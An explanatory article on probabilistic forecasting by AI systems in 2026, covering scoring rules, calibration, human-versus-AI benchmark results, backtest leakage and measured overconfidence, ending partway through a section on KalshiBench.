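# Why capable AI systems still make confident forecasting errors

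## What a probabilistic forecast is and what counts as an error

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance that something will happen as a number between 0 and 1, such as a 0.7 chance that a central bank cuts its rate in March. Meteorologists, economists and bookmakers have long published such forecasts. In the last few years, language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue it, and can therefore answer questions and use tools such as web search) have started to produce them too. An AI forecaster is a system that gives probabilities for future events, usually by running a language model with search several times and combining the results. On some tests, the best of these systems now come close to the accuracy of superforecasters, people with a record of ranking among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, and they take minutes to do what takes a person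 days. They are still overconfident, which means that they state probabilities nearer to 0 or 1, or ranges narrower, than the outcomes justify.

To call a forecast overconfident, we need to know what counts as an error, which is not obvious when the forecast is a probability. If a system gives an event a 90% chance and the event does not happen, the system may not have made a mistake.

### From a question to a probability

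Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of a commercial system from FutureSearch. The blogger asked it how likely Americans' rate of respiratory infections was to halve by 2040. The system started three subagents, copies of the model that each pursue one line of research, and after five minutes it answered 7%, with 212 sources and a bill of $8. Its stated reason was that many things would all have to go right, from a defence against about 200 viruses to mass use of a product against a mild illness. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

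Published designs for such systems closely resemble each other. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one developed at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents receive the same question. Each writes a search query, reads the results, uses them to choose the next query, and finally settles on a probability. The agents work independently, and their paths can diverge considerably. One may miss the key article, while another may rely on the wrong comparison, so the system collects ten forecasts per question. A supervisor, which is another run of a language model, then looks for points on which the ten forecasts disagree, runs its own searches to resolve them, and proposes a new probability. If the supervisor reports high confidence in its correction, the system replaces the average of the ten forecasts with the new probability. Otherwise, it uses the average.

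The last step is a fixed formula that pushes the result away from 50%, because Alur and colleagues found that their models hedged towards it. With their setting, 85% becomes about 95%. This helps if the models are in fact hedging, but on questions where 85% was already right, it would make the forecast overconfident.

On 498 questions, the developers reported an average Brier score (explained below; lower is better) of 0.118 for a single run, 0.114 for the mean of ten runs, 0.1125 with the supervisor and 0.108 for the whole system. Most of the benefit of repetition came from the first five runs. A simpler supervisor, which just read the ten forecasts and gave its own number, did worse than the plain average, apparently because the model gave too much weight to outliers.

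Other teams vary parts of this design. The system in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) is instructed to start from the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened (here, how often announced mergers go through), and then weigh the details of the deal. It takes the median of five runs. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) has the agent keep a probability and a written summary of the evidence, and revise both as it searches. *LEAP* (2026) proposes assessing each piece of evidence separately and then combining the assessments, whereas in most recent systems the language model still produces the final probability itself.

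Averaging has a simple piece of arithmetic behind it, which Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, apply to AI forecasters:

error of the average = average error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their mean

If two runs produce forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.10. The average forecast, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.09. The 0.01 reduction comes entirely from the disagreement between the runs, so averaging two forecasts of 0.7 would not reduce the error.

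### One miss and a hundred forecasts

A sound 90% forecast allows for failure one time in ten, so a single miss is compatible with perfect forecasting. It is also very weak evidence against the forecaster. If these "90%" events really happened 70% of the time, for example, a miss would be only three times as likely.

A well-calibrated forecaster who makes a hundred forecasts at 90% should expect about ten misses, give or take three. Twenty or more would happen by chance in roughly one in 500 such sets, and thirty almost never. A set of forecasts can therefore be plainly overconfident as a whole, even though nobody can tell which individual probabilities were wrong.

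The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but a hundred forecasts that all depend on the same election behave more like one forecast. Even when the questions are independent, a hundred is too few to detect small differences between forecasters, since someone who is right 90% of the time can easily get only 87 of them right by chance.

### Scoring rules

The percentage of questions a forecaster got right is a poor summary of their record. Astral Codex Ten points out that it depends on how hard the questions are; a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow shows no skill. The percentage also ignores how confident each forecast was.

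A scoring rule uses the stated probability itself. Write p for that probability and y for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two rules in widest use are

Brier score = (p − y)²

logarithmic score = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

and in both a lower number is better. The second is just the negative logarithm of whatever probability the forecaster gave to the thing that actually occurred. A forecaster who always states 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 on every question, which makes 0.25 a handy mark for knowing nothing.

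Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that, on average, a forecaster does best by stating the probability it really holds and does worse with any other number. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, who wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.70. A forecaster who states 0.95 gets a Brier score of 0.0025 if the event happens and 0.9025 if it does not, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.2725. The table gives the same calculation for other stated probabilities and other rules.

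| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected absolute error | Expected share "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.2725 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 0.70 probability. Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, stating 0.70 gives the best expected score, and stating 0.95 gives a worse one than an uninformed 0.50, even though 0.95 favors the more likely outcome. Expected absolute error, |p − y|, is lowest when the forecaster states 1.00, although the measure looks just as reasonable. The share of wrong answers is the same for 0.70 and 0.95. Training or selecting forecasters on absolute error therefore rewards overconfidence, and anyone who uses the share of right answers instead cannot detect it.

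If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where the second term is the penalty for exaggeration. In the example, the first term is 0.21, which would remain even if the forecaster stated the true chance, and the 25 points of exaggeration add 0.0625.

This penalty is hard to see in a short record. The forecaster who states 0.95 scores better than the honest one whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten. Over a hundred independent questions of the same kind, the exaggerator has the better total score only if at least 83 of the events happen, and the chance of that is well under 1%.

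The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when forecast probabilities are close to 0 or 1. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares forecasts of solar flares, and the Korean Space Weather Agency's has a better Brier score (0.184) than Trinity College Dublin's (0.193). On the logarithmic score the Korean forecast is infinitely bad, because it gave a probability of zero to something that then occurred. The economist Reinhard Selten, quoted in the paper, thought it unacceptable for a rule to treat such a slip as "an unforgivable sin". Someone who has to insure against an event that was forecast as impossible might well prefer the logarithmic score. In practice, many builders avoid the issue. Aitchison and colleagues, for example, use a form of the logarithmic score but limit every combined forecast to between 5% and 95%.

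Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that two forecasters' scores are directly comparable only if both answered the same questions. The Bridgewater system scored 0.075 on one set of prediction-market questions and 0.126 on another, but the difference does not by itself show that the system got worse.

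### Calibration and discrimination

A single score mixes two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. A second forecaster gives 60% on every day that turns out wet and 40% on every day that turns out dry. This forecaster discriminates perfectly but is very poorly calibrated, because it always rains after a 60% forecast and never after a 40% forecast.

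The average of any proper score splits accordingly:

mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

As Waghmare and Ziegel explain, miscalibration is the distance between the forecasts and the best calibrated forecasts one could make from them, discrimination is how much those recalibrated forecasts improve on always stating the overall frequency, and uncertainty is the difficulty of the problem itself. In the town, uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The first forecaster's Brier score is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and the second's is 0.16 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.16. The second forecaster scores better despite being badly calibrated, and anyone who noticed the pattern could improve its forecasts by reading 0.60 as 1 and 0.40 as 0. Relabelling can't improve the first forecaster's score, because its forecast is the same every day. Overconfidence is part of the miscalibration term, so a system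 can be overconfident and still rank events very well.

Machine-learning papers often report calibration alone, as the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the forecasts into groups by stated probability and computes

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |f_g − c_g|

where N is the number of forecasts, n_g the number in group g, f_g the share of events in the group that happened and c_g the average probability stated there. If 80 of a hundred forecasts at 0.9 come true, and 60 of a hundred at 0.6, the ECE is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0 = 0.05. The forecaster who states 0.30 every morning has an ECE of zero, so a low value is no sign of skill. The grouping matters as well. Put forecasts of 0.85 that come true 95% of the time together with an equal number at 0.95 that come true 85% of the time, and the group looks flawless. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) cites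 the finding that minor changes in grouping can produce drastically different pictures of calibration. An ECE without its grouping is therefore hard to interpret.

For quantities such as a temperature or a share price, forecasters often give a range. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges:

coverage = (number of outcomes inside their range) / (number of ranges)

If a forecaster's 90% ranges catch only 70% of the outcomes, the ranges are too narrow, which is another form of overconfidence. A forecaster can catch 90% of outcomes just by giving very wide ranges, so Gneiting and Raftery recommend a score that also takes width into account. When the forecast is a whole distribution, meteorologists mostly use the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up the Brier scores for every threshold the quantity might exceed.

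All these measures describe performance on past questions, and they apply to new questions only to the extent that the new ones resemble the old. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the situations in which it is used. Astral Codex Ten raises similar doubts about long-term, society-wide questions, which seldom appear in tournaments.

### What reading can remove and what it cannot

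The "true chance" of 0.70 in the example means the best probability anyone could give with the information available at the time. More information would remove some of the remaining doubt, but nothing one could read today would remove the rest, because the deciding events have not happened or the people who know the answer have not disclosed it.

A language model on its own has a lot of uncertainty that more information could remove, because its training data stop at a date called the knowledge cutoff. (Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, caution that these dates are usually estimates and that later rounds of training may add newer facts.) Alur and colleagues ran their system with and without search on live prediction markets, whose outcomes did not yet exist for search to find. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the Brier score was 0.361 without search and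 0.100 with it. Sixty-four questions is a small sample, but the gap is large, and 0.361 is much worse than the 0.25 that someone would score by answering 50% every time. A system whose forecasts stayed near 50% could not have scored so badly, so without search this one must have been confidently wrong fairly often.

Speed helps with this sort of doubt because it lets a system find the available information in minutes. Suppose a forecaster initially assigns 70% to every question in a batch. For half of them, a public filing exists that raises the probability to 95%, and for the other half, the absence of a filing lowers it to 45%. Checking for the filings reduces the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.1475. After that, reading more articles, however quickly, does not reduce it further.

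Now suppose there is no such filing for any of the questions, but a forecaster reads hundreds of articles and assigns 0.95 to every question. Its expected score rises to 0.2725, worsening by exactly as much as the other forecaster's improved. The two cases may look alike from the inside, since both forecasters read a lot and then reached a firm conclusion. A forecaster becomes overconfident in this way when it mistakes uncertainty it cannot remove for uncertainty it can. Articles that repeat the same report add no new evidence, and a system that treats them as if they did will grow more confident even though the chance of the event has not changed.

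The border between the two depends on when a forecast is made and what information the forecaster has access to. Alur and colleagues describe a market on whether xAI would release its Grok 4 model before the end of 2025. On 27 June, Elon Musk announced that the model would be released just after 4 July, and the market's implied probability jumped to between 95% and 99%. The day before, a few insiders may have known the plan, but nobody else could have reached the same confidence from public information.

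People disagree about how much of the uncertainty in world affairs can never be removed. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, think that trained humans are already close to the limit in forecasting geopolitical events, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform them. The blogger generally disagrees with them but admits to having found no decisive refutation of this claim. Kapoor and Narayanan may have put the limit in the wrong place, but there must be one. For example, none of the 212 sources behind the 7% for respiratory infections can contain the results of trials that nobody has run yet.

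## How well AI systems forecast in late 2026

AI forecasters have caught up fast with the best human ones, but nobody has yet shown that they are clearly better. In the middle of 2025, a team of professionals still beat a team of the best AI systems by a wide margin. A year later, the same kind of contest ended close to a draw. The debate now is mostly about how much such a draw shows, since some of the human forecasts are two years old and both sides could often get a good answer from a prediction market.

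### Six seasons against professionals

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, runs the most direct comparison of human and AI forecasters. It invites ten "Pros", forecasters with excellent records on the site, to answer a random sample of the questions it gives to AI forecasters, which it calls bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 round, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of these questions. They had three days for each one and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of those three days, without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus then picked the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros had not answered, and compared their combined forecast with that of the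 Pros.

The score for each question is

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened and h is the probability that the Pros gave to it. This is the difference between the two teams' logarithmic scores, times 100, so a negative number means that the Pros did better. The last column of the table gives a rough translation: if the Pros gave 70% to the thing that happened, it shows what the bots would typically have given. The summer figures come from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

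| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability where Pros gave 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes 0 (p = 0.935) | 70% |

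The Pros led all six times, but only three of the leads were statistically significant, all of them before 2026. The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large to be luck, since the two intervals are far apart. The further improvement from −1.25 to −0.26 could easily be noise (p = 0.784), so it is weak evidence about whether the bots will soon overtake the Pros.

In spring, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, which happens when the Pros have put little probability on what then occurred. The bots did best on questions with a numerical answer (+3.47) and worst on multiple choice (−5.02), though there were only nine multiple-choice questions.

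Individual Pros are still ahead of individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot. In summer, Wilson found that four of them outscored every bot and that Pros took six of the top ten places. The team result may be closer because the Pros had already read each other's forecasts, so combining them added little. Combining bots also has limits. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

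A tie on average score also doesn't mean the bots are well calibrated, since an overconfident system can tie by finding more of the relevant facts. Telling the Future, a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes roughly this combination of strong research and overconfidence. Its author writes that an AI agent can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in files from Ethiopia's electoral board. He now thinks the agents are close to human performance, but he still lists being "too confident in their reasoning" among their flaws.

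### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup

ForecastBench, the benchmark that Karger and colleagues introduced, is larger, with 500 yes-or-no questions in each round. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from templates using public data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents in armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and cover topics such as elections and wars. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

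In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in the comparison with superforecasters. Two xAI submissions had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and Google DeepMind's had 0.14.

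The p-value here is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. For Cassi it is 41%, so the data give no reason to think that the two differ in accuracy. The data don't prove that they are equal, though, because a noisy comparison can produce a high p-value even when one side is somewhat better.

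AI systems first matched the superforecasters on the dataset questions, in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only those questions. The Forecasting Research Institute gives more weight to the market questions because many of them call for judgment about one-off events, whereas dataset questions involve looking up data and working out base rates, which language models are especially good at. Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions as well.

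The institute cautioned that the confidence intervals overlap a lot, which fits parity better than AI outperformance, and that the ranking may shift as more questions resolve. It also noted that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time.

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. According to an Economist article in the Hindustan Times, AI systems also took second and fifth place. The questions covered topics such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would reach at least five people who had not been on a particular ship. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot and estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The bot beat four startups that had raised more than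 $15m between them.

The Cup is weaker evidence than the contests with the Pros. Its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and its horizon is only four months, according to the article. The scoring rewards whoever is closest to the truth for longest, which probably favors a system that can revisit every question every day. With hundreds of entrants, luck also strongly affects who comes first. Telling the Future calls such wins "exhibition results". The next Cup will not settle the matter soon, because it is scheduled to run until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

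### A human benchmark from 2024

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in the answer, replied to the parity claim within days. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems that improve every month with human forecasts from a single exercise in July 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated. They normally debate in teams and revise as news comes in, and the company cites randomized trials in which teams beat individuals. An earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, adds that about eight people answered each question, whereas even a small commercial order would get sixteen or more. It also points out that AI developers now know exactly what the dataset questions look like and can prepare for them, while the superforecasters answered them without preparation.

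The AI systems and the superforecasters also answered different questions, so the benchmark has to correct for difficulty. On market questions it does this by subtracting the market's own error:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous but detailed reanalysis of the benchmark's public data and code, calculates the superforecasters' adjusted score. On the 57 of their market questions that have resolved so far, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. This adjustment is not entirely fair, because forecasters tend to do better relative to the market on questions where the market is unsure. But when Dominus reweighted for the mix of questions the superforecasters happened to get, their score moved only to −0.0179. Differences in the questions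 therefore do not seem to explain why the AI systems caught up.

The public leaderboard converts adjusted scores to an index from 0 to 100, where higher is better and constant 50% forecasts get 50. The conversion depends on the difficulty of the whole question pool, so comparing index values from different months can't show whether forecasting skill has changed. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the pool had become harder, although none of their forecasts had changed. The order on any given day is unaffected, so Cassi's 76.6 in August was a real but small lead over the superforecasters.

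Much of Good Judgment's complaint does not apply to the Metaculus contests, where the Pros make new forecasts each season on the same questions as the bots and can talk to each other. *Not So Fast* approvingly mentions that Metaculus Pros had been winning "by a large margin", which was true of the four comparisons up to mid-2025. Metaculus did not publish the near-draw of spring 2026 until September. However, the Pros are a different group from Good Judgment's superforecasters, and they do not get months to update their forecasts.

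The Forecasting Research Institute has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Searches have found no results from it. Good Judgment expects little from the round if the design stays the same, since it would only restart the comparison from a later date.

### How much of the score is the market's

On market questions, ForecastBench shows each forecaster the market's price from the day the question set was put together, ten days before forecasts are due. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens amounts to a crowd forecast of 36%. A forecaster can do fairly well by copying it. The benchmark's team, quoted by Good Judgment, found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The model gave exactly the market's number on 26 of 122 questions.

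Dominus compared 527 entries with the market, each on at least 50 resolved market questions, and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. An adjusted score of zero means that a forecaster did exactly as well as the market price. Dominus randomly resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times to estimate how much its average adjusted score might vary by luck. With 527 tests, some entries will look significantly better or worse than the market by chance, so the counts reflect a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results at 5%.

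Dominus describes these 442 as worse than the price they were given, which slightly overstates the case. The adjusted score uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the one forecasters saw and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.0767, against 0.0843). Most entries still lose to the market when measured against the older price. On that measure, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying the price would have, though this count involves no test of significance.

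Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) came closest to beating it, both before the correction. Dominus argues that it is fair to use the uncorrected p-values for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference group from the beginning. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute singled it out for its high score on much the same data.

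A second comparison shows how much seeing the market price helps the models. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models, plain language models without search, on the same questions with and without the price in the prompt.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions | Approximate Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.25 |
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 | 0.24 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 | 0.10 |
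| The price shown, copied unchanged | 70.93 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.06 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Across 30 runs, seeing the market price typically improved a model's score by about 16 index points. Without the price, the baseline models did barely better than a coin flip. With it, they did much better but still scored below the price itself, so on average their changes to the market's forecast made it worse. They put too much weight on their own reasoning relative to the crowd's. These models could not search for news, however, so the result does not carry over directly to full systems that can.

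It is harder to tell how much independent judgment those full systems have. Some anonymous entries near the top of the leaderboard are within half a percentage point of the market price on 40% to 67% of questions. As Dominus stresses, this similarity doesn't prove copying. About half the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will be close to the market price when a question is nearly settled. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a self-published preprint from a group called Vaticinus Research, is more critical of language models and finds that the superforecasters add far more information. Like the other analyses, it relies on the only round with human forecasters.

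The superforecasters also saw the market price for all 90 of their market questions, and they used it. One of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". The comparison between humans and machines was therefore even-handed in this respect, and it measures the ability to improve on a crowd forecast that is already good. It is reasonable for a forecaster to use such a number. But many questions that governments and companies care about have no market, and a high score on ForecastBench's market questions is only weak evidence of how a system would do on those.

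Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test that supports the same conclusion. It compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI matched the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment reports that the superforecasters beat both in September 2025 by staying at 100% for a rate cut while the market was in the low 90s. This is weak evidence for a claim about judgment, because the Fed holds only eight scheduled meetings a year and a forecast of 100% scores only slightly better than one of 92% when the event happens. If the Fed had not cut rates, the 100% forecast would have received an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

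People who bet their own money against the market provide further evidence. According to the Economist article in the Hindustan Times, FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi grew by 6% between June and September, and one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94m in seven months. The developer's return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, but with so many traders, some must do very well by luck. FutureSearch's gain is too small, and its record too short, to tell skill from chance. Still, a trader can pick the few questions on which the system has a good reason to disagree with the market price, while ForecastBench requires it to answer every question, so a system could have a real edge on one question in twenty and show no edge on average.

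### Why backtests flatter

ForecastBench and Metaculus use questions about future events, so forecasts can't be scored until the answers are known. Developers can avoid the wait by running a backtest, in which they use questions with known answers and try to limit the model to information from before the event. They like backtests because they can change the system, rerun it on the same questions and learn from the difference within a day. Several claims that AI had matched or beaten top human forecasters before 2026 came from backtests.

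Phan and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions after recalibration, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd. Without that adjustment, which they did not apply to the crowd's forecasts, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Another researcher, Danny Halawi, informally tested the system on different questions and did not reproduce the result. Alur and colleagues tested the Bridgewater system more carefully. It scored 0.108 on two past ForecastBench rounds, compared with a superforecaster median of 0.111. They also measured leakage, meaning information about the outcome that reaches the model, and found it in 1.65% of search results.

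A leak rate that small could still matter because the lead is also tiny. Suppose a system would score 0.111 without leaks, the same as the superforecasters, but finds the answers to a few questions and scores a perfect 0 on them. It would need to do this on only 2.7% of the questions to bring its average down to 0.108. Each forecast draws on many search results, so the share of questions with at least one leak can be higher than the share of results with one. This doesn't show that leaks produced the lead, only that very few would be enough.

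*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how later information can leak into tests on past events. The most obvious route is search. A news site may update an article after the event but keep the original date, so a search engine that filters by date will still return a page containing the answer. Even pages that don't state the answer can give it away. For example, if a previously unknown official appears in every search result, something probably happened to him.

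The questions themselves can also leak answers. Suppose a developer runs a backtest in 2026 with every question like "Will the prime minister resign before 2030?" that has already resolved. Each of those prime ministers must have resigned, because otherwise the question would still be open. A system that has picked up this pattern can answer 100% without knowing anything about politics. A similar bias arises when people write questions from news reports after the fact, because they ask about the bank that collapsed and rarely about the hundreds that did not.

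The third problem is that a model whose training data run past the date of the question may have been trained on the outcome. Developers have tried to get around this by telling the model to pretend that it is an earlier date and to ignore everything it has learned since. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this by comparing models given that instruction with models that lacked the knowledge because their training had stopped earlier. If the instruction worked, the two groups should have scored about the same, but their Brier scores differed by 52%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem, even when the written reasoning mentioned nothing from after the pretended date. A forecast can therefore be contaminated even when a reader finds no sign of it in the reasoning.

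A model whose training stopped before the event can have an unfair advantage in a backtest too. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts and publishes backtests, acknowledges this about its own leaderboard, where the models' knowledge cutoffs run from June 2025 to May 2026. Claude Opus 5 did well on it, and the company saw no sign that the model's training had covered the outcomes. But its training had covered the news of spring 2026, which may have helped it search for the right things. A live user would get the same benefit from a recently trained model, but only for a few months, so the backtest makes newer models look like better forecasters in general than they are.

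All of these leaks distort confidence as well as accuracy. Imagine a system whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time on live questions. In a leaky backtest, hints about the outcome move it towards the right side more often, so its 80% forecasts come true perhaps 90% of the time. Its developer concludes that it is underconfident and adjusts it to raise those forecasts to 90%. On live questions, without the hints, they still come true only 80% of the time, so the adjustment has made the system overconfident by ten points.

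### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

All the results so far concern questions about whether something will happen, usually within months. In November 2026, after talking with staff of the Forecasting Research Institute, Astral Codex Ten accepted that AI had matched top humans on these questions and listed other kinds on which nobody has shown that it has.

Conditional questions ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. When the institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the condition. The staff expected gradual improvement. They would not guess whether current systems were better or worse than an average smart person, but thought they were still worse than top superforecasters.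 A new benchmark should give a better measurement within months.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. A forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, so if a hundred questions each have a condition with a 20% chance, about twenty will produce a score. A policy decision requires two such forecasts, for example the chance of a crash if the Democrats win and the chance if they lose, and only one of the two can ever be scored.

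Even two perfect conditional forecasts may not tell the user what they want to know, which is usually whether one thing causes the other. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a bad economy that helps the Democrats win in 2026 and is still bad in 2027. Some invented numbers show how misleading this can get. Say that the economy is equally likely to be bad or good before the election. If it is bad, the Democrats win with a probability of 0.8 and the economy stays bad with a probability of 0.7. If it is good, they win with a probability of 0.4 and the economy turns bad with a probability of 0.2. The election result has no effect at all. Then

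P(bad in 2027, given a Democratic win) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.53

P(bad in 2027, given a Republican win) = (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.33

Both forecasts are correct, but someone who reads them as advice will blame the Democrats for 21 points of risk that they did not cause. Forecasting separately for a good and a bad pre-election economy fixes this, because the difference disappears within each case. Ten yes-or-no background factors would require forecasts for 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team, though an AI system could make them for somewhat more money. At least one company tries this, but according to Astral Codex Ten there is no known study of how well it works. The method would fail if the list left out the factor that matters.

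Because history happens only once, the institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, which gives them the true distribution of outcomes with and without the change. Forecasting the real world is harder than forecasting a game, but the researchers hope that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions will be similar in both.

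Top human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year. Some of the experts count these misses as one large error, because everything in AI advances together. Others suspect that starting from the historical base rate and adjusting a little, which works almost everywhere else, fails in this field. The institute's staff said that telling a system to adopt the outlook of people who expect fast progress doesn't help, because the system just raises all its numbers without working out what would follow.

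There is almost no evidence on how well AI systems forecast over many years. ForecastBench has questions that run for up to ten years, but Good Judgment noted in April 2026 that only a fraction had resolved, mostly the shortest ones. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, believes human judgment still has an advantage over such long periods, and the Hindustan Times article adds that competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this. Astral Codex Ten mentions one encouraging study of forecasts over twenty-five years, but all its forecasters were human.

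A backtest could avoid a wait of decades by asking an AI about past years it knows nothing about. Telling a current model to forget those years does not remove its knowledge of them, so somebody would have to train a capable model exclusively on text written before them.

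## How large the overconfidence is

Overconfidence varies widely with the task. On yes-or-no questions about current events, five language models without search were 4.5 to 16 percentage points more confident than they were accurate. In another test, eleven models gave ranges that should have contained the right number 90% of the time but did so 62% to 79% of the time. One model overestimated its chance of solving open problems in mathematics by 51 percentage points.

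All these figures are for bare models, where the forecast is a single answer from one language model. There is some evidence that full forecasting systems are too cautious before their final adjustment.

### Yes-or-no questions without search

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The questions resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and about 40% resolved "yes". Each model received the question and its resolution criteria but no news. The prompt told the model to be calibrated, write out its reasoning, answer yes or no, and give its confidence from 0 to 100.

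The published ECE ranged from 0.120 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 ran with extended reasoning and used about two million tokens (pieces of words) on the 300 questions. Nel concluded that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. On the 104 questions where GPT-5.2 gave a number of 90 or more, its average number was 95.9 and its listed accuracy was 33.7%.

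That accuracy is suspiciously low, because a model that is right a third of the time on yes-or-no questions could be right two thirds of the time by reversing its answers. Another table in the same paper shows a very different result. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 27.7% of the answers it gave with over 90% confidence, so it was right on about 72%.

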